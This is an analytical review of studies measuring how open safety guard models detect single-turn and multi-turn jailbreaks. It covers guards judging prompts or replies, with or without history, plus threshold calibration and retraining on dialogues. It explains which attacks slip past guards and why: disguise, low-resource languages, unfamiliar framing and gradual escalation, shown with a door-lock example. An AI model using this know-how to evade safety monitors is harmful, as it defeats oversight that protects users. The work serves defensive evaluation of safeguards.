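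| Attack | Turns | Llama Guard on prompts: pass rate | WildGuard on prompts: pass rate | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, Llama Guard on replies | Attack success, WildGuard on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the internet | One | 56.3% | 3.3% | 7.8% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| GCG | One | 39.0% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| AutoDAN | One | 48.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
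| TAP | One | 46.0% | 6.0% | 13.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | One | 68.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% | 39.0% | 9.0% |
| DrAttack | One | 84.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| MultiJail (Bengali) | One | 95.2% | 79.7% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| ActorAttack | Several | 96.7% | 75.7% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| X-Teaming | Several | 100% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

Llama Guard missed 39% to 68% of the first five kinds of attack, so its recall had less room to fall than WildGuard's when the attacks moved to several turns. With Vicuna as the chatbot, WildGuard let through similar shares of attacks, 1% to 9% for those five kinds and 95% for X-Teaming. Llama Guard let through every LLM-Fuzzer attack on Vicuna, which matches its result on X-Teaming, although LLM-Fuzzer uses a single message.

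The study's harmless items are 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 alarming-looking prompts from OR-Bench, all single-turn. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts, far below the 78.9% in Mozilla.ai's test, which may have used a harder part of the benchmark. The study includes no harmless dialogues, so its results don't show how many more false alarms would result from lowering a guard's threshold to catch more multi-turn attacks.

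Wang also led the development of SelfDefend, one of the nine defences, which asks a language model to look for harmful content or intent in a prompt. Its two versions let through 70.2% and 76.7% of ActorAttack and nearly all of X-Teaming, so the comparison does little to promote it. This connection to SelfDefend also has little bearing on the difference between the open guards' single-turn and multi-turn results.

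*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports even lower recall on multi-turn prompts. The team used ActorAttack to expand simple harmful questions into multi-turn ones, then gave Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard only the user's side of the conversation. Llama Guard 3's recall was 0% on all three test sets, and WildGuard's was 2%, 0% and 1%.

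This seems to conflict with the *SoK* result, in which WildGuard flagged 24.3% of ActorAttack dialogues. The unit of counting may explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues turned 600 simple questions into 3,000 multi-turn ones, which is five for each, the same as ActorAttack's maximum number of messages. They may therefore have scored every message separately and counted innocent-looking opening messages as attacks. If WildGuard stops 24.3% of five-message dialogues at the first alarm, and its verdicts on the messages are independent, the share of messages it flags is

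1 − (1 − 0.243)^(1/5) ≈ 5.4%.

That's still higher than 0% to 2%, but much closer. Zhang and colleagues also gave WildGuard only the user's messages, and it failed to stop 69.8% of MHJ attacks in time. That result is more in line with *SoK*.

Huang and colleagues report a recall of 79% to 100% for their own defence, G-Guard, which builds a graph of the people, things and topics mentioned across the user's messages to classify the latest one. However, G-Guard also looks up similar labelled questions in a database drawn from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, the same sources as the test sets. On the HarmBench set, WildGuard's accuracy and recall were both 2%, and it raised no false alarms. These results are possible only if the set contained few or no harmless items, in which case a system that flagged everything would match G-Guard's perfect score there.

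The comparison was also uneven. G-Guard is designed to use earlier messages, but Huang and colleagues don't specify whether Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard received them. The near-zero recall is believable for guards that judge ActorAttack messages one at a time, but it's much weaker evidence of how Llama Guard 3 performs with a full transcript.

### Guards that judge the reply

Without a guard, ActorAttack succeeded against Llama 3 with 22.7% of the 600 scripts, or about 136. With Llama Guard checking the replies, the rate was 22.3%, and with WildGuard it was 14.8%. Llama Guard therefore stopped two of the successful scripts, and WildGuard stopped 47, or about a third.

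Wang and colleagues also report a pass rate for guards on replies, but it can't be compared with the pass rate for prompts. The reply pass rate equals the attack success rate for every attack and guard, so it seems to count only attacks that got a fully harmful reply and escaped the guard. Llama Guard's pass rate on ActorAttack is 96.7% for prompts and 22.3% for replies, but nearly all of the difference comes from attacks that wouldn't have produced a fully harmful reply even without the guard.

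Most single-turn attacks rarely worked on Llama 3, so there were few successful attacks for a guard to stop. Attacks worked much more often on Vicuna, which makes its results more useful for comparing guards on replies. The percentages below are calculated from the attack success rates with and without each guard. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming are missing because their text changes between runs.

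| Attack on Vicuna | Successes without a guard | Share stopped by Llama Guard on replies | Share stopped by WildGuard on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the internet | 474 of 1,000 | 47% | 86% |
| GCG | 89 of 100 | 55% | 96% |
| AutoDAN | 66 of 100 | 8% | 95% |
| DrAttack | 78 of 100 | 50% | 88% |
| MultiJail (Bengali) | 80 of 315 | 2% | 24% |
| ActorAttack | 143 of 600 | 3% | 31% |

The calculation assumes the chatbot gave the same replies in each run. It probably did, because the success rate stayed exactly the same whenever a simple filter for garbled text let through every prompt in one of these sets.

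DrAttack's disguise mostly stops working once the chatbot has answered. WildGuard let through about half of the DrAttack prompts but stopped 88% of the successful attacks when it judged the replies. With ActorAttack, the guard missed most of the harmful replies as well. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the attacker's harmful goal along with the chatbot's output, which may be one reason it judged replies harmful that the guard missed. A guard that receives only an innocent-looking question and its answer may reasonably class the same answer as harmless.

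Some of the multi-turn results are odd and call for caution. ActorAttack succeeded about as often against Vicuna (23.8%) as against Llama 3 (22.7%), although GCG succeeded far more often against Vicuna (89%) than against Llama 3 (13%). Both ActorAttack rates are also well below the 72.7% average that Ren and colleagues reported for its unadapted scripts on five chatbots. Adding SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles some of the characters in a prompt, raised ActorAttack's success rate on Llama 3 from 22.7% to 89.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM works mainly against attacks like GCG, but that wouldn't explain why it made ActorAttack about four times as successful. The multi-turn scripts may have been run differently for different defences.

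In the X-Teaming results on replies, the attack succeeded 95% or 96% of the time with a guard and 91% without one. With 100 goals and a new run of the attack each time, a difference this small could easily be chance, so it doesn't mean that the guards helped the attacker. But neither guard gave any measurable protection.

#### What "session-level" means

Wang and colleagues call the guards applied to replies "session-level", meaning that they consider the context of the entire conversation, and conclude that such guards are highly vulnerable to advanced multi-turn attacks. If the guards had received every turn, this would be a serious finding about guards with full history.

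The paper describes the guards' input inconsistently. In one place the guards rely on "dialogue history (both input and output)", and in another they use the chatbot's input and output. Given its input format, WildGuard more likely received a single exchange. The first Llama Guard can take a full transcript, but it is unclear from the paper whether it received one.

The false positive results also suggest that the guards were given only a single exchange when classifying replies. WildGuard's false positive rate on OR-Bench was above 10% on prompts and below 5% on replies. OR-Bench consists of single prompts, so the improvement must have come from the chatbot's answer, although Wang and colleagues credit context from "the entire interaction history". The results on replies therefore don't show whether guards fail on multi-turn attacks when they have the whole conversation.

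#### When a "conversation" is one exchange

Results that seem to show guards doing better on conversations have a similar problem with terms. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 19 guards on a benchmark of more than 100,000 items based on published safety policies. They list multi-turn conversations among its formats and report that 12 of 14 guards had a higher F1 on conversations than on single statements or instructions about code, as did 13 of 14 in cybersecurity. The average gain was more than 5%.

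In at least four of the benchmark's eight domains, including code, a "conversation" is one user request and one reply. The code results therefore compare judging a request alone with judging it alongside the reply, and they don't test the effect of earlier turns. In the insecure-code part, adding the reply raised Llama Guard 4's F1 from 45% to 61% and its recall from 30.5% to 56.4%. Its false positive rate also rose, from 4.9% to 28.3%, so an operator might well prefer to judge the request alone despite the lower F1.

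In law, adding the reply often made detection worse. Kang and colleagues wrote requests that would break professional rules for lawyers and rephrased them to sound well-intentioned. They collected answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and discarded the refusals. The table shows the results for rules from the American Bar Association.

| Guard | Request only: recall | Request only: false positive rate | Request and reply: recall | Request and reply: false positive rate |
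|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 33.3% | 59.7% | 34.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.8% | 62.4% | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 54.8% | 1.1% | 55.4% | 1.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 69.9% | 14.0% | 2.7% | 0% |

Llama Guard 4 flagged harmless requests about as often as harmful ones, so it seems to have reacted more to the subject than to the intent. ShieldGemma flagged nothing, which isn't surprising since Google's policies don't cover fraud or forged documents. Granite Guardian's recall fell sharply when the reply was added. The labels may be part of the reason, since o4-mini could have given a harmless answer to a request worded to sound well-intentioned. A guard that judged the answer would then be right to pass it, but the benchmark would count this as a miss.

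Neither *SoK* nor the G-Guard paper reports multi-turn results for ShieldGemma or Llama Guard 4, and the GuardSet-X results described here for both models cover single exchanges. *LLaVAShield* tests Llama Guard 4 on multi-turn dialogues, but those dialogues mix text and images. The older Llama Guard's scores are not a substitute for the missing results, and GuardSet-X's "conversation" scores do not measure multi-turn recall.

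### Turns, disguise or unfamiliar attacks

The single-turn results in *SoK* show that an attack can get past a guard in one turn. WildGuard let through a larger share of the Bengali prompts (79.7%) than of the ActorAttack dialogues (75.7%). The Bengali prompts come from a dataset of harmful requests in many languages, so WildGuard's difficulty with them is mainly the language. DrAttack and GCG are both single-message attacks that use the same 100 instructions, but WildGuard let through 50% of the DrAttack prompts and only 2% of the GCG ones. The way the request is hidden must account for most of that difference.

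Kang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they aimed single-turn attacks at the guards themselves. They took harmful items that five strong guards had all flagged and added text designed to change the verdict. A 5B version of Granite Guardian then let through 92.8% of the items, and NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive let through 67.7%. WildGuard did much better, letting through 19.8%.

Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation. Many single-turn attacks have been public for years, and developers may have trained guards on them or on similar text. Young (2025) looked for this effect in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by running ten open guards on 1,300 single prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. About half of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or corporate business.

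Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8% and an 8B Granite Guardian at 81.0%. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

Accuracy on the two sets isn't strictly comparable, because the public set has a larger share of harmless prompts, which a lenient guard would get right. By the study's totals, 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful. Qwen3Guard made 117 errors on that set, so its recall was at least 85% even if every error was a missed attack. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, and Qwen3Guard got only 49 of the 145 right, so its recall there was at most 36%. Its recall was therefore at least 49 percentage points lower on the new prompts, a gap too large for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts to explain.

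So Qwen3Guard missed about two thirds of the new single-turn attacks. That's close to WildGuard's miss rate on multi-turn attacks, although the guards and the attacks are different. Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in the guards' training data. The new prompts may also be harder, because a professional framing hides the intent better than a well-known jailbreak template. In either case, a guard's recall on familiar single-turn attacks can be a misleadingly high baseline. Some of the apparent drop in recall on conversations could come from unfamiliar wording, which would lower recall on single messages too.

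Llama Guard's single-turn recall may already be low. Young tested Llama Guard 3 in two sizes and a community copy of the 7B Llama Guard. The models correctly classified 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones, so a recall of 0% on multi-turn attacks is a smaller drop than it first appears. In Meta's own test, Llama Guard 3 8B had a recall of 94.3% on prompts. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the test sets define harm. More than half of Young's harmful prompts are jailbreaks collected from the internet, and a role-play template with no forbidden request doesn't clearly fall under any of Meta's content categories.

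Young's results also depend on how he prompted the guards. He gave each model a system prompt designed to produce a safety verdict and took one answer at a low but non-zero temperature. A 5B Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's older text guard sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. For Granite, one possible cause is a departure from IBM's template, which IBM warns about. The same Granite model had the smallest gap between public and new prompts, at 6.5 points, so a small gap alone is little evidence that a guard is safe to use.

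X-Teaming allows a closer comparison between single-turn and multi-turn attacks because it uses the same 100 instructions as five single-turn attacks. WildGuard missed 98% of X-Teaming's attacks, but only 6% of TAP's and 0% of LLM-Fuzzer's. Adaptation alone can't explain the gap, since TAP and LLM-Fuzzer also adapt. But TAP used Vicuna 13B as its attacking model and LLM-Fuzzer used GPT-3.5, while X-Teaming used Qwen2.5 32B, which is newer and probably much more capable. Wang and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of turns, which would require giving the same attacking model the same goals and number of attempts, and limiting it to one message in half of the runs.

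*SoK* nevertheless provides some evidence that multi-turn attacks cause a distinct problem. This evidence comes from comparing WildGuard with GuardReasoner and the two versions of SelfDefend, all used as prompt filters.

| Attack | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | SelfDefend, harmful content | SelfDefend, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 50.0% | 36.0% | 59.0% | 13.0% |
| MultiJail (Bengali) | 79.7% | 34.9% | 75.2% | 58.4% |
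| ActorAttack | 75.7% | 74.0% | 70.2% | 76.7% |

The pass rates vary widely on the two single-turn attacks. Reasoning more than halved the pass rate on Bengali prompts compared with WildGuard, and the SelfDefend version that first identifies the user's intent caught most of the DrAttack prompts. Neither approach made much difference on ActorAttack, where all four pass rates fall between 70% and 77%. Similar training data probably doesn't explain the similar results on ActorAttack, since the guards' results on the other two attacks would then be closer together as well.

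A simpler explanation is that only about a quarter of the ActorAttack scripts contain a message that looks harmful by itself. A guard that is better at interpreting text can reassemble a DrAttack request because all the fragments are in one message. But if the guards judged each ActorAttack message separately, as WildGuard's format suggests, better reasoning couldn't make up for the absence of the rest of the conversation.

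## Does showing the guard the earlier turns help?

Showing the earlier turns has so far mostly not helped one released guard, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same dialogues with and without those turns. With the earlier turns, the guard missed far more of the attacks written by a language model. On attacks written by people, they changed each result by only one to three dialogues, usually for the better.

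### The same guard with and without history

Pairs of language models generated the simulated attacks. One model played the attacker and received a general topic such as travel or sports, a harmful objective, and one of 13 multi-turn strategies, including Crescendo and ActorAttack. The other played the chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5. Each pair produced one set of dialogues with the chatbot behaving normally and one with a compliant chatbot, told to fulfil the attacker's last request even if it was harmful. The attacker models also produced the harmless dialogues by asking for information on the same topics. Each of the four test sets contains 208 attacks and 208 harmless dialogues.

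For the human attacks, the researchers took the user messages from MHJ and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the replies. The harmless dialogues in these sets are real conversations from WildChat. These sets are much smaller, with 86 attacks and 86 harmless dialogues for the normal chatbot and 89 of each for the compliant one.

The table shows Llama Guard 3 1B's results at the threshold where it stops 5% of harmless dialogues. When the guard judges replies, the figure is the attack success rate, and when it judges user messages, the figure is the share of attacks it failed to stop by the first malicious message.

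| Attacks | Chatbot | Replies, no history | Replies, with history | User messages, no history | User messages, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (Gemini) | Compliant | 47.6% | 73.1% | 59.1% | 86.5% |
| Simulated (Gemini) | Normal | 22.6% | 60.6% | 63.5% | 86.1% |
| Simulated (GPT) | Compliant | 28.4% | 59.1% | 70.2% | 85.6% |
| Simulated (GPT) | Normal | 22.1% | 42.8% | 66.3% | 86.5% |
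| Human (MHJ) | Compliant | 68.5% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| Human (MHJ) | Normal | 40.7% | 37.2% | 79.1% | 76.7% |

Showing the guard the earlier turns made its results on the simulated attacks worse in all eight comparisons, by 15 to 38 percentage points. The margin of error on each figure is about 7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The choice of threshold is not a plausible explanation either, because the results also got worse in all eight comparisons when the threshold was set so that the guard stopped 1%, 10% or 15% of harmless dialogues.

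On the GPT dialogues with the compliant chatbot, showing Llama Guard the history removed most of the protection it gave. When it checked the replies without history, 59 of the 208 attacks succeeded, compared with 123 when it had the history. At least 132 would have succeeded without any guard, because that many succeeded when HarmBench's classifier checked the user's messages and stopped almost none of the attacks in time.

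On the human attacks, the differences are too small to interpret individually. With the normal chatbot, for instance, 32 attacks succeeded with history and 35 without it, and the margin of error is about 10 points. Across the four thresholds, history helped in 11 of the 16 comparisons, made no difference in four and hurt in one. These comparisons reuse the same dialogues, so they are far from independent and suggest a small benefit at most.

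### Possible reasons for the loss

Zhang and colleagues didn't test any explanation for why the guard performed worse with the earlier turns, and their results are compatible with several. They varied only whether the guard received those turns, and kept its training, instructions and size the same.

Meta may have trained Llama Guard mostly on short inputs. Its documentation doesn't say how many multi-turn examples it used, so a seven-message transcript could be unlike most of the training data. There is some indirect evidence from a different kind of detector that earlier messages can help. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) fine-tuned a text encoder to separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Their detector classifies a new text by whether the nearest cluster of known examples is harmful or harmless. On one set of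 multi-turn attacks, it classified more conversations correctly when given all the user's messages so far than when given only the current one.

But Qiu and Li had chosen the detector's settings on complete prompts, with the whole attack in one text, so a single message from the middle of a dialogue was less like those prompts than the full history was. The attacks also used word-substitution ciphers and spread their instructions over several turns, so some messages may have made no sense without the earlier ones. The result shows that history can help a detector whose training suits it, at least on attacks like these. Retraining a guard on dialogues, as in *Defensive M2S* (2026), tests the explanation more directly.

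Harmless text in the earlier turns may also make a harmful message harder for the guard to detect. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested this with documents instead of dialogue. They added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as a chatbot with a search tool might do. Across Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models, the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its verdicts changing.

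On harmless requests that sound alarming, most of the changes instead corrected false alarms. The passages therefore seem to push the guards towards "safe" whether or not the request is harmful. A single passage caused most of the effect and adding more had little further effect, so the length of the text was probably not the main cause. This counts somewhat against long inputs being the problem, although an encyclopedia passage differs from an earlier turn.

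A general push towards "safe" can't explain the loss in the Llama Guard comparison, though, because the researchers set a new threshold for each version of the guard. If the history had lowered every "unsafe" score without changing how the dialogues ranked, a lower threshold would have restored the original result. Dilution could be the cause only if the history lowered the scores of attacks more than those of harmless dialogues. That could happen if most harmless dialogues already scored close to zero and had little room to fall.

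Sheta and colleagues' study of GradSafe gives mixed evidence on dilution. With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector's AUC on human attacks was 0.81 when it scored one user message at a time, 0.76 with three messages and 0.74 with all of them joined. In conversations with at least seven user messages, the drop from single messages to the full set was larger, from 0.86 to 0.74. With a Qwen model, joining all the messages gave the best AUC, but every result was close to chance. GradSafe also works very differently from a guard model, so these results only make dilution plausible.

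Llama Guard's instruction to judge only the last message is a weaker explanation. A guard that ignored everything else would get the same results with and without history. Llama Guard's results differed, so the earlier turns must have changed its verdicts on the last message, and on simulated attacks they mostly changed them for the worse. The instruction might still explain why the guard didn't gain from the history. *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring dialogues, notes that guards' verdicts don't refer to the order of turns even when the guards receive every turn. Rewording the instructions may not help much. When She and colleagues told their guards to ignore the retrieved documents, fewer verdicts changed in several cases, but for four of the five guards a larger share of the remaining changes to verdicts on requests were errors.

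The effect of the guard's size is the hardest to assess. With 1B parameters, the guard is the smallest Llama Guard 3, and a larger model might be better at connecting "and for that model?" with the message about the neighbour's lock. Sheta and colleagues ran the 8B version on successful Crescendo attacks and real harmless conversations. Its AUC was 0.14 when it judged each user message alone and 0.19 when it judged them all together. Both are far below the 0.50 expected by chance, so the small improvement has no practical value. They also removed the chatbot's replies, which Meta's format is meant to include. A fair test would run the 1B and 8B models on the same full transcripts, with and without history.

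### Guards that judged one turn at a time

WildGuard received no earlier turns in this study, yet it stopped far more simulated attacks than Llama Guard, which received the full transcript. The table gives attack success rates when each guard checks the replies, with its threshold again set to stop 5% of harmless dialogues.

| Guard | History supplied? | Simulated attacks (range over four sets) | Human attacks, normal chatbot | Human attacks, compliant chatbot |
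|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | No | 3.8%–23.6% | 34.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 9.6%–35.1% | 31.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | No | 22.1%–47.6% | 40.7% | 68.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Yes | 42.8%–73.1% | 37.2% | 69.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B | Yes | 45.7%–53.8% | 41.9% | 68.5% |

Nemotron, the other guard that received earlier turns, also did poorly on simulated attacks. But Zhang and colleagues didn't run it without history, and their prompt did repeat the instructions before the current turn, so the history may not be the cause. Qwen3Guard had the best results on human replies, even though it didn't receive the history that its format allows. It did much worse on user messages, where it failed to catch about 85% of the human attacks in time, compared with about 89% for Nemotron.

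Much of the large gap between the two columns for human attacks comes from the chatbot. With either chatbot, WildGuard stopped about a third of the human attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The normal chatbot gave a harmful reply in only 44 of the 86 attacks, judging by runs in which a guard stopped nothing. WildGuard cut that number to 30, preventing 14 of the 44 successes, or 32%. With the compliant chatbot, all 89 attacks would have succeeded, and WildGuard prevented 33, or 37%.

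The attacker model's instructions probably help explain why WildGuard did much better on simulated attacks. The model was told that the last message "must be a jailbreak prompt", so every simulated attack contains at least one message that tries to obtain harmful content. With the compliant chatbot, a harmful answer should follow. A single-turn guard can catch either the prompt or the answer without seeing the earlier turns. It would have much less evidence if the attacker ended with "and for that model?" and the chatbot's answer was equally vague.

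WildGuard usually caught simulated attacks before the last message. When it judged user messages, it failed to stop only 2.4% to 12.0% of them at or before the first message that the attacker had labelled malicious, compared with about 70% of human attacks. Many of the simulated attacks seem to be detectable from a single message, so they are a poor test of whether a guard can follow a conversation.

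However, the two groups of test sets differ in their harmless dialogues as well as their attacks. The simulated harmless dialogues are polite requests for information, so a guard can use a very sensitive threshold without stopping more than 5% of them. WildChat's real conversations are messier and require a higher threshold. The results for GPT-4.1, which has no threshold to adjust, suggest that this difference in harmless dialogues matters a great deal. The human attacks were easier for GPT-4.1 to catch. When it checked the compliant chatbot's replies, 28.1% of the human attacks succeeded, compared with 72.6% of the simulated Gemini attacks. Its only false alarms were on the real conversations.

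Sheta and colleagues compared human and automated attacks with the same set of harmless WildChat conversations and also found the automated attacks harder to detect. GradSafe, scoring single messages, had an AUC of 0.81 on human attacks and 0.50 on successful automated Crescendo attacks. Llama Guard 3 8B, given up to three user messages at a time, had AUCs of 0.45 and 0.15. Length may explain part of the difference. A longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score, and the researchers matched the length of the harmless conversations to the human attacks, which were longer than the successful Crescendo attacks (3.1 user messages on average). But the Crescendo messages were also neutral and formal, and they rarely stated the final request directly.

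So simulated escalation isn't always easier to catch than human escalation. The results depend on how openly the attacking model writes and on which harmless dialogues are used to set the threshold. WildGuard's low attack success rates on the simulated sets are good evidence that it can separate those attacks from bland questions about travel and sports, but much weaker evidence that it would catch gradual escalation in real traffic.

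### How Conf-Guard decides when to stop

Zhang and colleagues' method, Conf-Guard, uses a guard's scores in a rule for ending the conversation, with a threshold calibrated on known attacks. They don't retrain any guard.

The method first scores each turn. A guard-based score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the turn is unsafe, so a lower score means the guard rates the turn as more likely to be unsafe. For example, if a guard that checks replies assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.55 to the four turns of the door-lock dialogue, the scores are 3.9, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.6.

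Conf-Guard ends the conversation at the first turn whose score is at or below the threshold, before the user sees that turn's reply. With a threshold of 1.0, the user would see three replies but not the fourth, which explains how to open the lock. A threshold of 1.5 would end the conversation one turn earlier, and a threshold of 0.5 would let every reply through.

To choose the threshold, the operator needs known attacks with the first harmful reply labeled. For each attack, the method finds the lowest score up to and including that reply, which is the lowest threshold that would have stopped the attack in time. For the door-lock dialogue, it is 0.6. The method then sorts these values from low to high. With 19 known attacks and a target of 90%, it picks the 18th value, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.

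If a new attack comes from the same source as the 19 known ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In at least 18 of those places, the value is no higher than the chosen threshold and the method stops the attack in time, so the probability of stopping it is at least 18/20, or 90%. This guarantee holds even for a poor guard, but a poor guard needs a higher threshold and so stops more harmless dialogues.

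The argument requires the attacks to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the known and new attacks together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. This requirement applies to whole conversations, so an attacker can change tactics between turns without breaking the guarantee. But if attackers learn which conversations the guard ends and change their methods, the known attacks no longer represent the new ones. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. In repeated draws, the share of attacks stopped varied more with small calibration sets than with larger ones.

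When the guard checks replies, the guarantee covers the guard and chatbot together, so an attack that the chatbot refuses counts as stopped even if the guard didn't flag it. With the normal chatbot, 42 of the 86 human attacks never produced a harmful reply, so the chatbot alone would meet a target of stopping 45% of them. An operator who switches to a more compliant chatbot would have to calibrate again.

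### What the method gains

Calibration picks a point on the guard's existing trade-off between attacks stopped and harmless dialogues stopped. It can't improve that trade-off. To do so, Zhang and colleagues add a second score that measures how unusual a turn is. A separate model converts the latest message or reply into a list of numbers, and the method measures its distance to the five nearest turns in a collection of harmless conversations:

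outlier score = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 5.

A turn unlike anything in the harmless collection gets a low score. The operator can add this score to the guard's, stop when either score crosses its threshold, or stop only when both do. Stopping on either score keeps the guarantee, because a second score can only end a conversation earlier. If both scores must cross their thresholds, each needs a stricter target. For an overall target of 95%, each score has to catch 97.5% of attacks, so that their misses add up to no more than 5%.

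The researchers used separate validation dialogues to choose the best combination of guard and scores for each dataset. At the 5% threshold, the success rate of human attacks on the compliant chatbot fell to 47.2%, compared with 56.2% for the best single guard. On the normal chatbot, it fell from 31.4% to 19.8%. When Conf-Guard judged user messages, the share of human attacks missed fell from about 70% to about 60%. Each of these gains represents seven to ten attacks, so their exact size is uncertain.

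WildGuard already performed so well on simulated attacks that there was little room for improvement. Conf-Guard improved on the best single guard by at most 2 percentage points, and in one of the eight comparisons HarmBench's classifier did slightly better than Conf-Guard. The added score can also make results worse. When Llama Guard 3 1B judged the normal Gemini chatbot's replies without history, adding the score raised the attack success rate from 22.6% to 32.2%.

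For Llama Guard 3 with history, the validation procedure selected the outlier score alone in six of the eight simulated comparisons. On the compliant GPT chatbot's replies, replacing the guard's score with the outlier score, which uses no definition of harm, cut the attack success rate from 59.1% to 9.6%.

That result also adds to the doubts about the simulated dialogues. On user messages, the outlier score alone missed 23% to 45% of the simulated attacks, but 73% to 77% of the human ones. The simulated attacks apparently differ enough from the simulated harmless questions that a measure of unusual text can detect most of them. Real harmless conversations are more varied, so unusual text is a less reliable sign of an attack.

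The researchers illustrate Conf-Guard with a simulated dialogue about sports rivalries that ends with a request for help in framing an athlete. Conf-Guard stopped the dialogue at the second turn. The individual guards, at their default thresholds, flagged it between the fourth and sixth turns, except for HarmBench's classifier, which never did. The second message asks for historical examples of teams or fans unsettling their opponents, and the reply describes pranks such as fireworks outside a visiting team's hotel. The attacker model labelled that message malicious, but many harmless sports fans might ask the same question, and stopping there prevents the later harm only by refusing to answer it.

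A strong guarantee is also harder to achieve on the human attacks. While stopping 5% of harmless dialogues, the selected version of Conf-Guard could target detecting 85.5% of the simulated Gemini attacks with the compliant chatbot, but only 44.5% of the human attacks with a compliant chatbot. An operator could still set the target at 95%, but would have to accept stopping many more ordinary conversations.

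To see what happens when attackers change their methods, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on ten of the 13 strategies and tested them on the other three, ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door. They used the Gemini dialogues with the compliant chatbot. The system still stopped the promised share of attacks in most cases, but it sometimes fell short, for example when the underlying classifier was Llama Prompt Guard 2. This was a fairly mild change, since the same model wrote all the attacks under the same instructions, including the rule about the last message. Zhang and colleagues didn't test thresholds calibrated on simulated attacks against human attackers, which would be harder and more realistic.

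## Retraining open guards on conversations

Recalibrating a guard's threshold, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't require retraining, but it can't teach the guard anything new about conversations. Retraining on dialogues could supply the multi-turn examples that most developers left out of the training data. Few researchers have tried this with a released guard, and the most direct attempt gave opposite results for different guards.

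In *Defensive M2S*, published in January 2026, Hyunjun Kim of KAIST, a South Korean university, retrained Llama Guard 3 8B, NVIDIA's older text-only Nemotron guard and Qwen3Guard 8B. Each guard learned either from whole dialogues or from only the user's messages, arranged as a list. The main aim was to save computation, so the study compares results from the two forms of input with each other, not with those of the guards as released.

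### Whole dialogues and lists

The training set has 779 dialogues, of which 385 are attacks and 394 are harmless. Kim kept only dialogues with at least eight user messages, and they average 10.6. Some of the attacks come from Anthropic's red-teaming records and others from a 2024 collection by Gibbs and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues describe as attacks encoded with word-substitution ciphers. The harmless dialogues come from another Anthropic dataset. Meta, Google and IBM had kept only the opening message or exchange of Anthropic's dialogues, whereas Kim's training set includes later turns.

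The door-lock dialogue is too short for this training set, but it shows how the two forms differ. In whole form, the guard receives all eight messages, including the chatbot's replies. In list form, it receives four lines, each starting with a hyphen: the question about ordinary locks, the one about locksmiths, the message about the absent neighbour, and "and for that model?" Kim also tried numbering the lines and storing each message as a variable in short Python code.

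The list keeps the message about the neighbour, so the guard can still interpret the last question. It omits everything the chatbot wrote, including any options that the user then chooses between. Kim acknowledges this omission and the lack of tests against attackers who know about the method. Such an attacker could try to get the chatbot to put the incriminating details into its own replies.

The idea came from research on attacks. In 2025, Kim and others found that collapsing a multi-turn jailbreak into a single structured message often made it more effective. Kim reasoned that if the single message preserves what makes an attack work, a guard should be able to learn to recognise attacks from it.

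On SafeDialBench, the main test set, the average input to Llama Guard fell by 94%, from 3,110 tokens to 175, and the inputs to the other two guards fell by about as much. The saving is smaller when users write a larger share of the conversation. If every message in the door-lock dialogue were 200 tokens long, the list would only halve the input, from 1,600 tokens to 800. SafeDialBench's users write short messages, and most of the 3,110 tokens are presumably the chatbot's replies.

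Kim puts the saving in training at a factor of 93, with 169,000 tokens for the lists and 15.7 million for the whole dialogues. The larger figure assumes that a trainer adds one example for each turn, containing the dialogue up to that point. For ten turns with 100 tokens per message, that comes to

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 tokens,

compared with 1,000 for one list. It also counts 7.3 million tokens for having a chatbot write the replies. Anyone who already has dialogues with replies would save a factor of about 50.

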